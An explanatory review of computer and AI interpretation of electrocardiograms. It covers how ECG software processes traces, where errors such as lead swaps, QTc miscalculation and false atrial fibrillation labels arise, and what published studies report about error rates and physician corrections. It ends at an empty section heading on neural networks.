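# AI reading of electrocardiograms without specialist review: errors, over-reliance and the validation needed before clinical use

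## Electrocardiograms, the software that reads them and the people who act on the result

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Electrodes on the skin pick up small changes in voltage, and a machine draws them as a line over time. Doctors read the line to find heart attacks, abnormal heart rhythms and damage to the heart muscle. Programs have interpreted ECGs since around 1960, and most ECG machines now on sale can print an interpretation, according to *Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021), a history of the field from the University of Glasgow. Similar software runs in ambulances, wristwatches and patches that patients wear for two weeks, and anyone with a phone can send a photograph of an ECG to a chatbot.

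The software's reading often goes to someone who could not have interpreted the trace alone, such as a junior doctor at night, a paramedic or the patient. How much this matters depends on the kind of recording, how the software reached its answer, and whether a trained reader looked at the trace before anyone acted.

### The heartbeat on the trace

A normal heartbeat starts with an electrical impulse in the right atrium, one of the heart's two upper chambers. The impulse spreads across both atria and produces a low, rounded bump on the electrocardiogram, called the P wave. After a short delay it passes into the ventricles, the two lower chambers that pump blood to the lungs and the body. Their activation produces a tall, narrow spike called the QRS complex, which lasts about 80 to 100 milliseconds in adults. The PR interval is the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS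 complex.

After the spike, the line should run level for a moment, a stretch called the ST segment. When a blocked artery starves part of the ventricular wall of blood, this segment often rises in the views that face that part of the wall. The T wave follows as the ventricles recover electrically. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. It shortens as the heart speeds up, so programs also print a value corrected for heart rate (QTc). Some drugs and some inherited conditions lengthen the QT interval, which raises the risk of a dangerous ventricular rhythm.

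In atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular rhythm of the atria that raises the risk of stroke, the P waves disappear and the QRS complexes come at uneven intervals.

A lead is a view of the heart's electrical activity from one direction. The standard hospital recording, the 12-lead ECG, uses ten electrodes, one on each limb and six across the chest. Eight of the twelve leads are independent, and the machine calculates the other four from them. The recording lasts ten seconds, enough for about a dozen beats.

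A watch records a single lead, usually the voltage between the left wrist and a right-hand finger resting on the crown. This is often enough to show whether the rhythm is regular, but it misses most of the ventricular wall, and there is no second lead for comparison when the signal is noisy. Many watches also check the pulse with a light sensor. This isn't an ECG, but a warning from it may prompt the wearer to record one.

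An ambulatory ECG uses a portable recorder with wires (a Holter monitor) or an adhesive patch to record one or a few leads for days or weeks of ordinary life. It can catch intermittent rhythms that a ten-second recording in a clinic will usually miss, but it produces a great deal of data of uneven quality. A heart beating 70 times a minute produces about 100,000 beats a day, or 1.4 million over a two-week patch recording. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in Interpretation of Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, point out that these recordings carry more artefact (signal from movement or poor contact rather than from the heart) and that abnormal rhythms make up only a tiny part of each recording.

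### Rules, networks and language models

A rule-based program measures the waves and intervals and applies written criteria to the measurements. In an example from Sau and Ng (2023), *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, the program reports first-degree heart block, a delay between atria and ventricles, if the PR interval exceeds 200 milliseconds. Anyone who doubts the result can remeasure the interval and look up the threshold. The weak point is unusual cases that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee, according to Ramanathan and Trayanova (2026), *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist*.

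Developers train a neural network on labelled ECGs instead of writing criteria for it. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match labels such as "atrial fibrillation" as closely as possible. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review from September 2026, reports training sets of hundreds of thousands to millions of recordings. The labels can describe things that a person cannot see on the trace. For example, if developers pair each ECG with the result of a heart ultrasound, the network can learn to pick out hearts that pump weakly. However, nobody can point to the interval that produced the answer, and the network also learns any mistakes in the labels. Some software falls between rules and networks, with experts choosing the measurements and a statistical model learning from examples how to weigh them.

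Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn mainly from text, by predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Ramanathan and Trayanova regard them as tools for documentation and communication and warn that a fluent answer may not be based on any model of the heart. Many chatbots now accept images, so a patient can still give one an ECG and ask for a diagnosis. A language model can also write up the output of a separate ECG program, but the reading is then no more accurate than that program's output.

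Computer reading of ECGs began in Washington, DC, where Hubert Pipberger started work on three-lead recordings at a Veterans Administration hospital in 1957. Cesar Caceres's team at the National Institutes of Health turned to the 12-lead ECG in 1959. By about 1971 Glasgow Royal Infirmary was using a small computer for routine readings. *Artificial intelligence-based ECG analysis*, a German review, dates the first commercial program inside an ECG machine, Marquette's 12SL, to 1980. Hospitals still use its successors. The Glasgow group tried neural networks in the early 1990s and found no great advantage over ordinary criteria. Larger networks, and digital archives big enough to train them, changed that in the 2010s.

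### Who looks at the trace

Strictly, specialist review means that a cardiologist or an equally trained reader checks the trace itself before anyone acts on the result. Hospitals do less of this than you might think from their paperwork. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) describes the routine at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, which recorded 769,088 resting ECGs between 2011 and 2023. A descendant of the 1980 program drafts a report in real time, and a physician then edits or accepts it. A few physicians did the great majority of this reading, and no physician ever reviewed some of the reports. When the review comes hours after the draft, it corrects the record, but a nurse or junior doctor may already have acted on the draft.

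Outside the hospital's reading room the users are more varied still. *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, from a Japanese task force, counts doctors in other fields and paramedical staff among them, alongside cardiologists. Who sees the trace, and what the missing specialist would have done, changes with the setting:

| Setting | Who sees the trace before someone acts | What "without specialist review" means there |
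|---|---|---|
| Hospital ward, 12-lead | A junior doctor or nurse, with the program's draft beside it | The specialist reads it later, or never |
| Emergency department or ambulance, 12-lead | An emergency physician or paramedic | A non-specialist decides whether to call the heart attack team |
| General practice, 12-lead | A general practitioner or nurse | No specialist sees it unless the practice asks for an opinion |
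| 12-lead software that looks for hidden heart disease | Any clinician, but the finding may not be visible | A specialist could look and still be unable to confirm it; only another test can |
| Ambulatory ECG with a technician | A technician checks the software's labels; a physician sees selected strips | No specialist sees most of the recording |
| Ambulatory ECG with software alone | Nobody, for most of the recording | Software chooses every strip that a physician might see |
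| Watch | The wearer, with a short verdict on the rhythm | The wearer decides whether to seek care |
| Chatbot | The patient or a non-specialist | Nobody has to check the answer, or even whether the picture was readable |

These cases call for different evidence. A paramedic with a 12-lead ECG can at least overrule a program that misses an obvious heart attack. A physician who receives ten clean strips from a two-week patch cannot notice an episode that the software left out. For hidden heart disease, adding a cardiologist may do little, because a cardiologist's visual reading of the ECG is not the relevant check.

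The question of which human steps a program can safely replace is about as old as the programs, and the person checking the program's report has not always been a doctor. At the Mayo Clinic in the early 1970s, Ralph Smith's group taught experienced technicians to correct the reports of an early IBM program, and the technicians eventually worked independently.

### Counting right and wrong answers

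Every accuracy figure for such software comes from sorting cases into four cells:

| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Software flags it** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Software does not flag it** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software leaves alone:

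Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Someone who has just received a result needs a different pair of numbers. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who do not:

PPV = TP / (TP + FP)

NPV = TN / (TN + FN)

PPV depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the condition. Of everyone tested, a fraction equal to sensitivity × prevalence has the condition and gets a flag. Another fraction, (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence), does not have it and gets a flag anyway. PPV is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

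PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Positive predictive value (PPV) falls when a condition is rare, because even a small error rate among many healthy people produces a lot of false alarms. *Automated ECG Interpretation* gives an example in which sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, prevalence is 5%, and PPV is only 17.4%. The same program can therefore look trustworthy in a cardiology clinic and poor among healthy watch owners. Negative predictive value (NPV) rises as the condition becomes rarer. If it is rare enough, even a program that never flags anybody will have an excellent NPV, so a high NPV means little unless sensitivity is reported with it.

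Neural networks usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the software flags a recording. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Many papers don't choose a threshold and instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises performance over all possible thresholds. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. According to the Glasgow history, AUC alone gives a user little idea of how the software will perform from day to day, particularly outside the site where its developers built it.

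The judgement or test used to decide whether a condition is present is called the reference standard, and changing it can change how accurate a program appears. A European project, Common Standards for Quantitative Electrocardiography, showed this in 1991 with a database of 1,220 patients. It assessed competing programs against both the patients' clinical diagnoses and the consensus of eight cardiologists. Programs that used conventional criteria agreed better with the cardiologists, whereas programs that used probabilities agreed better with the clinical diagnoses. For example, if a patient has a thickened left ventricle but an almost normal trace, a cardiologist and a rule-based program might both call the ECG normal. The program would then be counted as correct against the cardiologist's reading, even though both had missed the condition.

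### Why people want software to do the reading

Part of the reason is a shortage of readers. *Who will care for the heart?* (Carboo, Kwaah and Mensah, 2026) tracked the US cardiology workforce from 2005 to 2023. According to Becker's ASC Review's *Cardiology's looming workforce cliff*, it found that the number of cardiologists grew to 22,843, but the population grew faster, so the number per 100,000 people fell from about 7.10 to 6.78. Nearly 65% of cardiologists were 55 or older by 2021. The National Center for Health Workforce Analysis' *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) gives a much higher count for 2023, at 34,430. Both counts use American Medical Association data, so they presumably define the specialty differently. Federal projections listed in Becker's Physician Leadership's *The physician shortage by specialty in 2038* put the supply of cardiologists at 85% of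 demand in 2038. These figures show pressure on the specialty as a whole, but they don't measure hours spent reading ECGs or the size of the reading backlog.

*An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms*, a 2024 review, puts the number of ECGs at around 300 million a year. Cedars-Sinai, a single medical centre, averaged roughly 160 a day over 13 years. Ambulatory recordings are additional, and no cardiologist is going to read 1.4 million beats one by one. For these recordings, the realistic alternative to software alone has long been software plus a technician.

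Skill also varies, even among people whose job includes reading ECGs. A systematic review of 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants, which NEJM Journal Watch summarised, found a pooled accuracy of 42% for medical students, 56% for residents and 69% for practising physicians. *Electrocardiogram Interpretation Competency of Primary Health Care Physicians* tested 257 doctors in Saudi Arabia between 2023 and 2024 and rated the ECG knowledge of 74.3% of them as poor. Answering a questionnaire differs from assessing a patient with chest pain, but results from live practice aren't very reassuring either. *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians* compared senior emergency physicians with cardiologists on 905 ECGs from two university emergency departments and an emergency medical service. The two groups' readings were similar for 78%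 of the ECGs, but on major abnormalities they agreed in only 66%.

Cardiologists and cardiology trainees did better than everyone else in the systematic review, but their accuracy was still only 75%. A single cardiologist is therefore a less reliable standard for judging software than the phrase "specialist review" implies. A program could also make a fair number of mistakes and still improve on the reading that a patient would otherwise get, especially at night, in an ambulance or in a small general practice.

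## How software turns a trace into a diagnosis, and where errors enter

The danger of a program's mistake depends partly on whether the person reading the printout could spot it, which depends on where in the processing the mistake began. *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a joint statement of American cardiology societies, divides computer analysis into five stages. The machine records and filters the signal, finds the beats and averages them, marks where each wave starts and ends, takes measurements, and classifies the trace. A reading that a non-specialist will act on also depends on someone attaching the electrodes and on the program putting its result into words.

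| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode placement and contact | Voltages on the skin | Twelve leads | Swapped arm electrodes |
| Filtering | The raw signal | A steadier, cleaner signal | A shifted ST segment, a lost pacemaker spike |
| Beat detection | The filtered signal | The time of each beat, and an average beat | A T wave counted as a beat |
| Wave boundaries | The average beat | The start and end of the P wave, QRS complex and T wave | A small P wave missed |
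| Intervals | Boundaries and beat times | Heart rate, PR, QRS, QT and QTc | A QTc that is wrong by tens of milliseconds |
| Classification | The measurements | Candidate diagnoses | Extra beats labelled as atrial fibrillation |
| Decision threshold | A measurement or score | Yes or no | A tiny difference that flips the answer |
| Printed statement | The yes-or-no results | Words on the page | A weak finding under an alarming name |

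Usually each step hands the next one a plain number, with no record of how doubtful it was.

### Electrodes and filters

Limb lead I is the voltage at the left arm minus the voltage at the right arm, lead II is left leg minus right arm, and lead III is left leg minus left arm. If someone swaps the two arm electrodes, the machine still subtracts in the same order, so lead I comes out upside down and leads II and III change places. The signal is clean and the later measurements may be accurate, but they describe a trace recorded with the electrodes in the wrong places.

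Ramadurai, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal*, screened 1,000 ECGs at a hospital in Chennai, repeated the suspicious ones after checking the electrodes, and confirmed a swap in 15. The machine's software detected none of them. The true number may be higher, because nobody repeated the ECGs that looked normal, and the most common swap (left arm with left leg, eight cases) is hard to see. *An interesting electrocardiogram caused by lead reversal* gives estimates of limb lead reversal ranging from 0.4% of outpatient ECGs to 4% of those in intensive care.

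Misplaced electrodes can create false signs of disease or hide real ones. *Myocardial Infarction Simulated From Improper Telemetry (MISFIT)* describes a man whose ECG after an operation suggested a new heart attack because someone had reversed the arm electrodes. It also cites a small experiment with volunteers, one of whom had signs of an old heart attack on the baseline trace. Moving that person's chest electrodes up by one rib space produced a normal ECG.

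An electrocardiogram needs filtering because breathing makes the line drift slowly, while muscles and mains electricity add a fast ripple. T waves are slow too, at roughly 1 to 2 cycles per second (Hz), so a filter that removes the drift can change the shape of the end of the heartbeat. According to the 2007 statement on standardization, a traditional analogue filter that cuts off everything below 0.5 Hz can distort the ST segment, where doctors look for a heart attack. The statement recommends a lower cut-off of 0.05 Hz for routine filters, or up to 0.67 Hz for digital filters that leave the timing of the waves intact. For the upper cut-off, it recommends at least 150 Hz in adults. Some machines offer a 40 Hz setting, which gives a cleaner trace but invalidates any diagnosis that relies on the height of the waves.

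Software can miss pacemaker pulses, which generally last less than half a millisecond. A program that works on 500 samples a second has two milliseconds between samples, so a pulse can fall between them and go unrecorded. Recorders therefore sample much faster at the input, some at 10,000 times a second or more, and mark the pulses separately. Even so, modern pacemakers often produce pulses too small to see on the trace. When the software misses them, it attributes the rhythm to something else. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) shows the paced rhythm of an 85-year-old man that the machine reported as atrial flutter, a fast, regular rhythm related to atrial fibrillation, with a blocked conduction branch.

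### A wrong beat becomes atrial fibrillation

The program now looks for QRS complexes, the tall spikes. It separates the ordinary beats from the unusual ones, lines up the ordinary ones and averages them into a single representative beat. Averaging suppresses noise, and programs that measure an averaged beat give more consistent results than programs that measure each beat or a single selected beat. Averaging also discards real differences between beats, so an abnormality that comes and goes during the ten-second recording can disappear from the measurements.

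Suppose a heart beats regularly, once every 800 milliseconds, so the intervals between beats are 800, 800, 800 and 800. If the program mistakes a jolt of movement 300 milliseconds after a beat for a QRS complex, the list becomes 800, 300, 500, 800, 800. If it misses a weak beat instead, the list becomes 800, 1,600, 800. Either way, a regular rhythm now looks irregular. The program then searches for P waves, which the movement that caused the false beat may well have hidden. Irregular intervals and no P waves are the textbook signs of atrial fibrillation, so the program correctly applies its rule to wrong measurements and prints "atrial fibrillation".

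Premature beats, which many healthy people have, can lead to a false label of atrial fibrillation even when the trace has no noise. They make the rhythm irregular, so the program has to find the P waves to distinguish it from atrial fibrillation. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, had experts re-read 988 ECGs from Swedish primary care that a program had labelled as atrial fibrillation or flutter. The experts found 89 wrong labels, some of which led to treatment. Of the 62 false labels of atrial fibrillation, 40 were on ECGs that showed a normal rhythm with premature beats.

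Of the 80 flutter labels, 27 were false, and 12 of those 27 patients had a normal rhythm. In one of them, movement of the left leg had produced a regular ripple that the program mislabelled as flutter waves. A careful reader could have spotted this because the ripple was absent from lead I, the only one of the three standard limb leads that doesn't use the left leg. The program either didn't compare the leads or gave the comparison too little weight. Lindow and colleagues knew of no publication that describes in detail how a standard program detects atrial fibrillation, so their account of its logic is an informed guess.

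Software can also detect P waves that are not there. In atrial fibrillation the atria sometimes produce coarse waves that resemble P waves. The *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, written by a Japanese task force, reports that 51 of 272 consecutive wrong readings from a cardiology clinic were missed atrial fibrillation. The program had classified the coarse waves as P waves and reported their odd spacing as a conduction block or a harmless irregularity. The task force regards P-wave recognition as a primary factor in overall diagnostic accuracy, and notes that P waves are small, sometimes flat, and can be hard even for experts to recognise.

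Heart-rate errors can distort the corrected QT interval as well as the rhythm statement. Kraik and colleagues report that programs sometimes count T waves as QRS complexes, which doubles the reported heart rate. If the true rate is 60 beats per minute and the QT interval is 400 milliseconds, the corrected QT is also 400 milliseconds. At a false rate of 120, the usual formula gives 566 milliseconds, which looks like a medical emergency.

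### Twenty milliseconds at the end of the T wave

The corrected QT interval (QTc) deserves a closer look, because clinicians often stop a drug when it reaches 500 milliseconds. The usual correction is Bazett's formula, in which RR is the time between beats in seconds:

QTc = QT / √RR

A patient with a QT interval of 400 milliseconds and a heart rate of 100 beats per minute has an RR interval of 0.6 seconds. Dividing 400 by the square root of 0.6, which is 0.775, gives a QTc of 516 milliseconds. If the program places the end of the T wave 20 milliseconds too early, the QT interval becomes 380 and the QTc becomes 491, which is below the 500-millisecond threshold. Dividing by a number below one enlarges the 20-millisecond error to about 26, and the enlargement is greater at faster heart rates.

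Twenty milliseconds is only the width of the printed line on standard paper, as Hnatkova and Malik (2019) point out in *Sources of QTc variability*. The T wave usually has no sharp end, because it fades gradually into the baseline or into a small further wave. Kligfield, Badilini and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of automated interval measurements by widely used algorithms in digital electrocardiographs*, ran seven commercial programs on the same 800 digital ECGs. Average QT values differed between programs by up to 9.3 milliseconds, and by up to 12.8 milliseconds in people with one inherited form of long QT syndrome. Differences on single ECGs were often larger. These were favourable conditions, because one of the researchers had already removed noisy traces and those without P waves. The study had no reference measurement, so it can't show which program is right.

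The choice of correction formula can cause a larger error than a misplaced T wave. Fridericia's formula, which divides by the cube root of RR instead of the square root, gives 474 for the patient above, well below the threshold even with the T wave correctly placed. Hnatkova and Malik recorded a resting healthy man twice, ten seconds apart. His QT interval was 428 both times, but his heart rate had dropped from about 73 to 53, so Bazett's formula gave 474 and then 403. The QT interval takes minutes to adapt to a new heart rate, and a correction based on his heart rate over the previous five minutes gave 417 and 419. Hnatkova and Malik advise against using Bazett's formula for clinical decisions. Few users can check any of this. *A MATLAB Algorithm to Automatically Estimate the QT Interval* notes that machines don't disclose their methods in detail, and that many cardiologists trust the printed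 QTc regardless.

### From measurements to words

Even when the measurements are accurate, the diagnostic criteria can be wrong for the patient. Manufacturers sometimes set them broadly because a missed heart attack is worse than a false alarm. The Japanese document describes one such false alarm, in which a healthy 37-year-old man received a printed diagnosis of acute heart attack at an employment check-up, probably because of a harmless variant that slightly raises the ST segment in many young people. Other errors come from failing to combine findings. A 50-year-old woman with dizziness and a heart rate of 35 had a complete block between atria and ventricles, a condition that needs a pacemaker. The machine printed "first degree" block, the mildest kind, with a slow heart rate. The program had apparently not established that the P waves and QRS complexes were independent of each other.

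The software then applies a threshold to turn a continuous measurement into a yes or no. Mean PR intervals differed by up to 3.6 milliseconds between the seven programs in the 2018 comparison. If a person's PR interval is close to 200 milliseconds, one hospital's machine may therefore report first-degree block and another's a normal ECG, even though the heart has not changed.

Errors can enter last in the wording of the report, and these matter most to a reader who can't judge the trace. The Japanese task force criticises programs for listing diagnoses alongside descriptions of the trace as if the two were equivalent. A slight change in the first two chest leads may be reported as "Brugada syndrome suspected", which names an inherited disorder that can cause sudden death, or as "incomplete right bundle branch block", which sounds unimportant. A non-specialist would refer the patient to a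 cardiologist immediately after reading the first, but would probably do nothing after reading the second.

### How neural networks fail

A neural network skips the steps in the middle rows of the table and turns the filtered signal directly into a score, but errors from electrodes and filters still reach it. Developers usually also resample every recording to a common rate. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz give 200 or 250 samples a second as common choices, which puts samples four or five milliseconds apart, too far apart to capture a pacemaker pulse. They also warn that performance can drop catastrophically when developers take a model to hospitals with different ECG machines without standardising this preparation.

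Since the network has no explicit PR interval or P wave measurement to check, developers often provide a map of the parts of the trace that most influenced its answer. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Ozek, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), a company-led study, presents such maps for a network that looks for weakly pumping hearts. The maps highlighted the QRS complex both when the network was right and when it raised a false alarm, so they would give a doctor little help in telling the two apart.

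A network can also score well by recognising the recorder instead of the disease. If a cardiology ward uses one make of recorder and a check-up clinic uses another, the make predicts the diagnosis. To test for this, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysioTRACE*, fitted simple classifiers on top of existing ECG models, using records in which the recorder and the diagnosis tended to go together. They then reweighted the test records to reverse that association, and compared the loss of accuracy with that of a control classifier fitted without it. One model, ECGFounder, relied on the recorder, and removing a single component of its internal representation eliminated 91% of the extra loss. In another model, the suspect component also carried diagnostic information, so removing it would have made the diagnoses worse. A third test, on recorders that had almost no link with diagnosis,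 found no reliance. Such shortcuts therefore occur in some cases but not all, and finding them takes a deliberate test. Even then, an apparent reliance on the recorder may partly reflect the period, the workflow and the kind of patient, which vary with it.

An ordinary classifier has to give every input a score, even one unlike anything in its training data. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) compared eight models that all did very well on one twelve-lead test set. With only lead I, which is what a watch records, five of them lost more than two-thirds of their test score, while the other three kept over 70%. The output may give the user no sign that the model is unreliable on such an input. A rule-based program, by contrast, can't measure a chest lead that is missing.

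The score may also be misleading. A score is calibrated if, among people who receive "30%", about 30% have the condition. Ozek and colleagues tested their network on 4,092 patients from three sites not used in its development. It predicted an average risk of 28.4%, but only 8.72% of the patients had the condition. They expected the overestimate because they had overrepresented patients with weak hearts during training so that the network would learn to recognise them. A standard correction, fitted on separate patients, lowered the average prediction to 8.6%.

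The area under the curve (AUC) stayed at 0.878 throughout, and the network flagged exactly the same patients before and after. AUC depends only on how the scores rank patients, so a paper can report an excellent AUC for software whose percentages are off by a factor of three. AUC also doesn't show whether a cut-off is still suitable, because a cut-off is only meaningful for the exact model it was set on. When the researchers trained a version without the overrepresentation and kept the cut-off at 0.45, sensitivity fell from 81.2% to 75.6% although the AUC barely changed.

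Recalibrated probabilities may become less reliable when recording conditions change. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) examined an atrial fibrillation detector whose average gap between stated confidence and actual results was 0.087. Recalibration reduced the gap to 0.059, but the corrected probabilities became less reliable when the researchers added noise to the recordings. Recalibration assumes that new recordings resemble the ones used to tune it, and a recording from a moving patient may not.

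### Photographs and printouts

A photograph of a paper trace adds steps between the recorder and the diagnosis. Software has to find the page, correct for the camera angle, separate the curve from the grid, identify each lead, and convert millimetres back into time and voltage. Standard paper runs at 25 millimetres a second, with 10 millimetres to a millivolt. A printed line half a millimetre wide blurs time by 20 milliseconds, whereas the digital original might have had a sample every 2 milliseconds. In the common layout of three rows and four columns, each lead gets only two and a half seconds, or about three beats, so the software has few beats to average.

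Some distortions in a photographed ECG partly cancel. If the camera angle shrinks the whole page sideways by 5%, a QT interval of 400 milliseconds appears to be 380, but the time between beats also shrinks, from 0.6 to 0.57 seconds, so Bazett's formula gives 503 milliseconds instead of 516. A curled page shrinks some parts more than others, so the errors don't cancel in the same way. Cropping is worse, since software can be left to guess the paper speed or the lead labels if the picture omits them. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz accept paper ECGs as input only if their quality is comparable to the digital original, which a quick phone picture in a busy clinic will often not be. Software that labels the picture directly, without first converting it to a digital trace, gives no measurements that a person could check.

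### Refusing to read a trace

Software can guard against bad input by checking the signal first and returning "unreadable" if it fails. This check can catch a loose electrode, a flat lead or heavy movement. It can also catch some electrode swaps, because exchanging the right arm and right leg electrodes leaves lead II almost flat, as *Simulating Arbitrary Electrode Reversals in Standard 12-Lead ECG* explains. It misses swapped arm electrodes and chest electrodes placed one rib space too high, because both produce a clean signal. A separate test can look for the odd wave directions that an arm swap causes, but the machine in Chennai either lacked this test or had one that didn't work.

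Comparing the trace with the patient's earlier ECG works much better. *False Alarm Reduction in Self-Care* reports 99.99% sensitivity and 100% specificity for detecting cable swaps this way, on three-lead recordings with mathematically simulated swaps. The method needs a correctly recorded earlier ECG. Training combined with technical changes also cut cable reversals from 4.8% to 1.2% in one study that *Simulating Arbitrary Electrode Reversals* cites.

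The Swedish data give a rough idea of how many rhythm errors a signal-quality check could prevent. Of the 89 wrong labels, 9 came from traces with major disturbance, 27 from traces with minor disturbance and 53 from clean traces. Rejecting only the traces with major disturbance would have prevented about a tenth of the errors. Rejecting every trace with any disturbance would have prevented at most 40%, and it would also have discarded some correct readings. The researchers didn't count those because they graded signal quality only where the label was wrong.

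Software can also decline to give a diagnosis when its score indicates uncertainty, and *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* tests rules for doing this. Such rules could catch clean but ambiguous traces that pass a signal check. But they rely on the score measuring uncertainty accurately, and the same study found that noise made the scores less reliable.

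## How often automated 12-lead readings are wrong

Published error rates for automated 12-lead readings range from about 10% to 40% of ECGs. Much of this variation comes from differences in which patients were studied, what counted as an error, and whether the person judging the program had already seen its reading. As of 2021, nobody had published reliable large-scale figures for ordinary practice, according to the Japanese *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*.

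### A conventional program against blinded readers

The highest of those rates comes from Wrocław in Poland, where Kraik and colleagues recorded ECGs from 526 adults with various cardiovascular complaints. They used one machine, the Spacelabs Cardioexpress SL12, with its built-in program. Specially trained medical students read the traces first. Two cardiologists then checked the readings independently, without seeing the program's answer, and settled any disagreements by consensus. By this standard the program read 319 ECGs correctly and 208 incorrectly, an error rate of 39.5%. (The two numbers add up to one more than the number of patients.)

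The paper breaks down the mistakes for 193 of the misread ECGs. The program missed a finding on 112 of them and reported one that wasn't there on 111, so 30 had both kinds of mistake.

The percentages in the abstract are easy to misread. They show ischaemia (signs of poor blood supply to the heart muscle) wrongly diagnosed in 16.1% and missed in 22.3%, but these are shares of the 193 misread ECGs, not of all patients. Even the paper's own discussion slips, and treats the 22% as the share of patients with ischaemia whom the program failed to diagnose. The abstract also gives 28% for over-called arrhythmias, whereas the detailed results list 41 ECGs, which is 21.2%. Dividing the counts by all 526 patients gives a better idea of how often each mistake happened:

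| Finding | Wrongly reported | Share of misread ECGs | Share of patients | Missed | Share of misread ECGs | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemia | 31 | 16.1% | 5.9% | 43 | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Conduction | 42 | 21.8% | 8.0% | 28 | 14.5% | 5.3% |
| Rhythm | 41 | 21.2% | 7.8% | 33 | 17.1% | 6.3% |
| Enlarged or thickened chambers | 4 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 18 | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| Other | 4 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 3 | 1.6% | 0.6% |

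Sensitivities can't be calculated from these counts because the paper doesn't give the number of patients with each finding. If 100 patients had ischaemic signs, missing 43 would mean a sensitivity of 57%. If 200 did, it would be 78.5%. The ischaemia category also covers any change in the ST segment or T wave in at least two leads, including traces of old heart attacks, so the 43 misses can't all be counted as emergencies. Five of the errors involved pacemakers, but the paper doesn't give the number of patients who had one.

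The program misread 31.7% of ECGs from people under 60 and 46.4% from people aged 60 or over, whose ECGs tend to have more findings to misread. Kraik and colleagues tested a single device, and only on patients with symptoms, so the 39.5% error rate can't be generalised to every device or to routine check-ups.

Other studies report much lower rates. Guglin and Thatai, in a 2006 study cited by Kraik and colleagues, found that 206 of 2,072 ECGs (10%) were misread. *Remote Analysis and Transmission System of Electrocardiogram in Prehospital Setting* compared a recording device's readings with specialists' readings of 19,265 ECGs sent by paramedics in Kazakhstan. It reports that the device had a sensitivity of 83.8% and a specificity of 95.5% for abnormalities overall. The paper's figures need some caution because its counts of normal and abnormal patients add up to well over the total.

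### What physicians change

Physicians' edits to a program's draft readings give a rough count of its errors. Chiu and colleagues compared drafts from GE's Marquette 12SL program with the final reports for 159,630 of the Cedars-Sinai ECGs. Physicians had changed 49,889 of the drafts, or 31.3%.

This isn't quite the hospital's overall rate, because the researchers left out reports that no physician had reviewed, as well as physicians who changed more than 95% of their reports. They also took only 10,000 random ECGs from each of the eight busiest readers, to keep those readers from dominating the sample. They counted any difference in the text as a change, so a reworded sentence counts as much as a missed diagnosis.

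Physicians most often added "prolonged QT interval", to 2,565 reports. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the program sets its QT threshold too cautiously, suppresses the statement when other abnormalities are present, or measures the interval wrongly. The next most common addition was "electronic ventricular pacemaker". Among the changed reports, 446 drafts and 2,036 final versions mentioned a pacemaker, which is consistent with software failing to detect tiny pacing pulses.

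The deletions were mostly about heart attacks. Physicians removed "inferior infarct" (heart attack damage to the heart's lower wall) from 1,925 reports and "anterior infarct" (damage to the front wall) from 1,371. They deleted about a quarter of the terms for conduction problems and a fifth of those for enlarged chambers, compared with 39.4% of ischaemia terms and 58.2% of pacemaker terms.

All of these deletion rates are too high because they are calculated only from the 49,889 reports that physicians changed. If a physician accepted an infarct label and changed nothing else, the report is left out of the calculation. The deletion rate among all automated "anterior infarct" labels must therefore be lower than 44.6%, although the abstract gives the impression that this is the overall rate.

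An unchanged report, however, may still be wrong. The physician starts from the program's answer and may just agree with it, and nobody in this study reread the unchanged ECGs without seeing the draft. Editing also depends on the reader. Physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. The eight busiest readers deleted 76.0% of pacemaker terms, while the others deleted 51.3%. Differences between patients may explain some of this, but it seems unlikely that the program made so many more mistakes for one group of physicians than for another.

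The same doubt applies to the fall in the editing rate, from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, by which time nearly all ECGs went through version 23 of the program. A better program may explain the fall, but Chiu and colleagues couldn't separate the software's effect from changes in staff or hospital habits, and the rate had risen to 47.6% in 2015–16 before it fell. To know how many of the unedited reports were right, someone would have to reread a sample blind, as the Polish cardiologists did.

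### Neural networks against a conventional program

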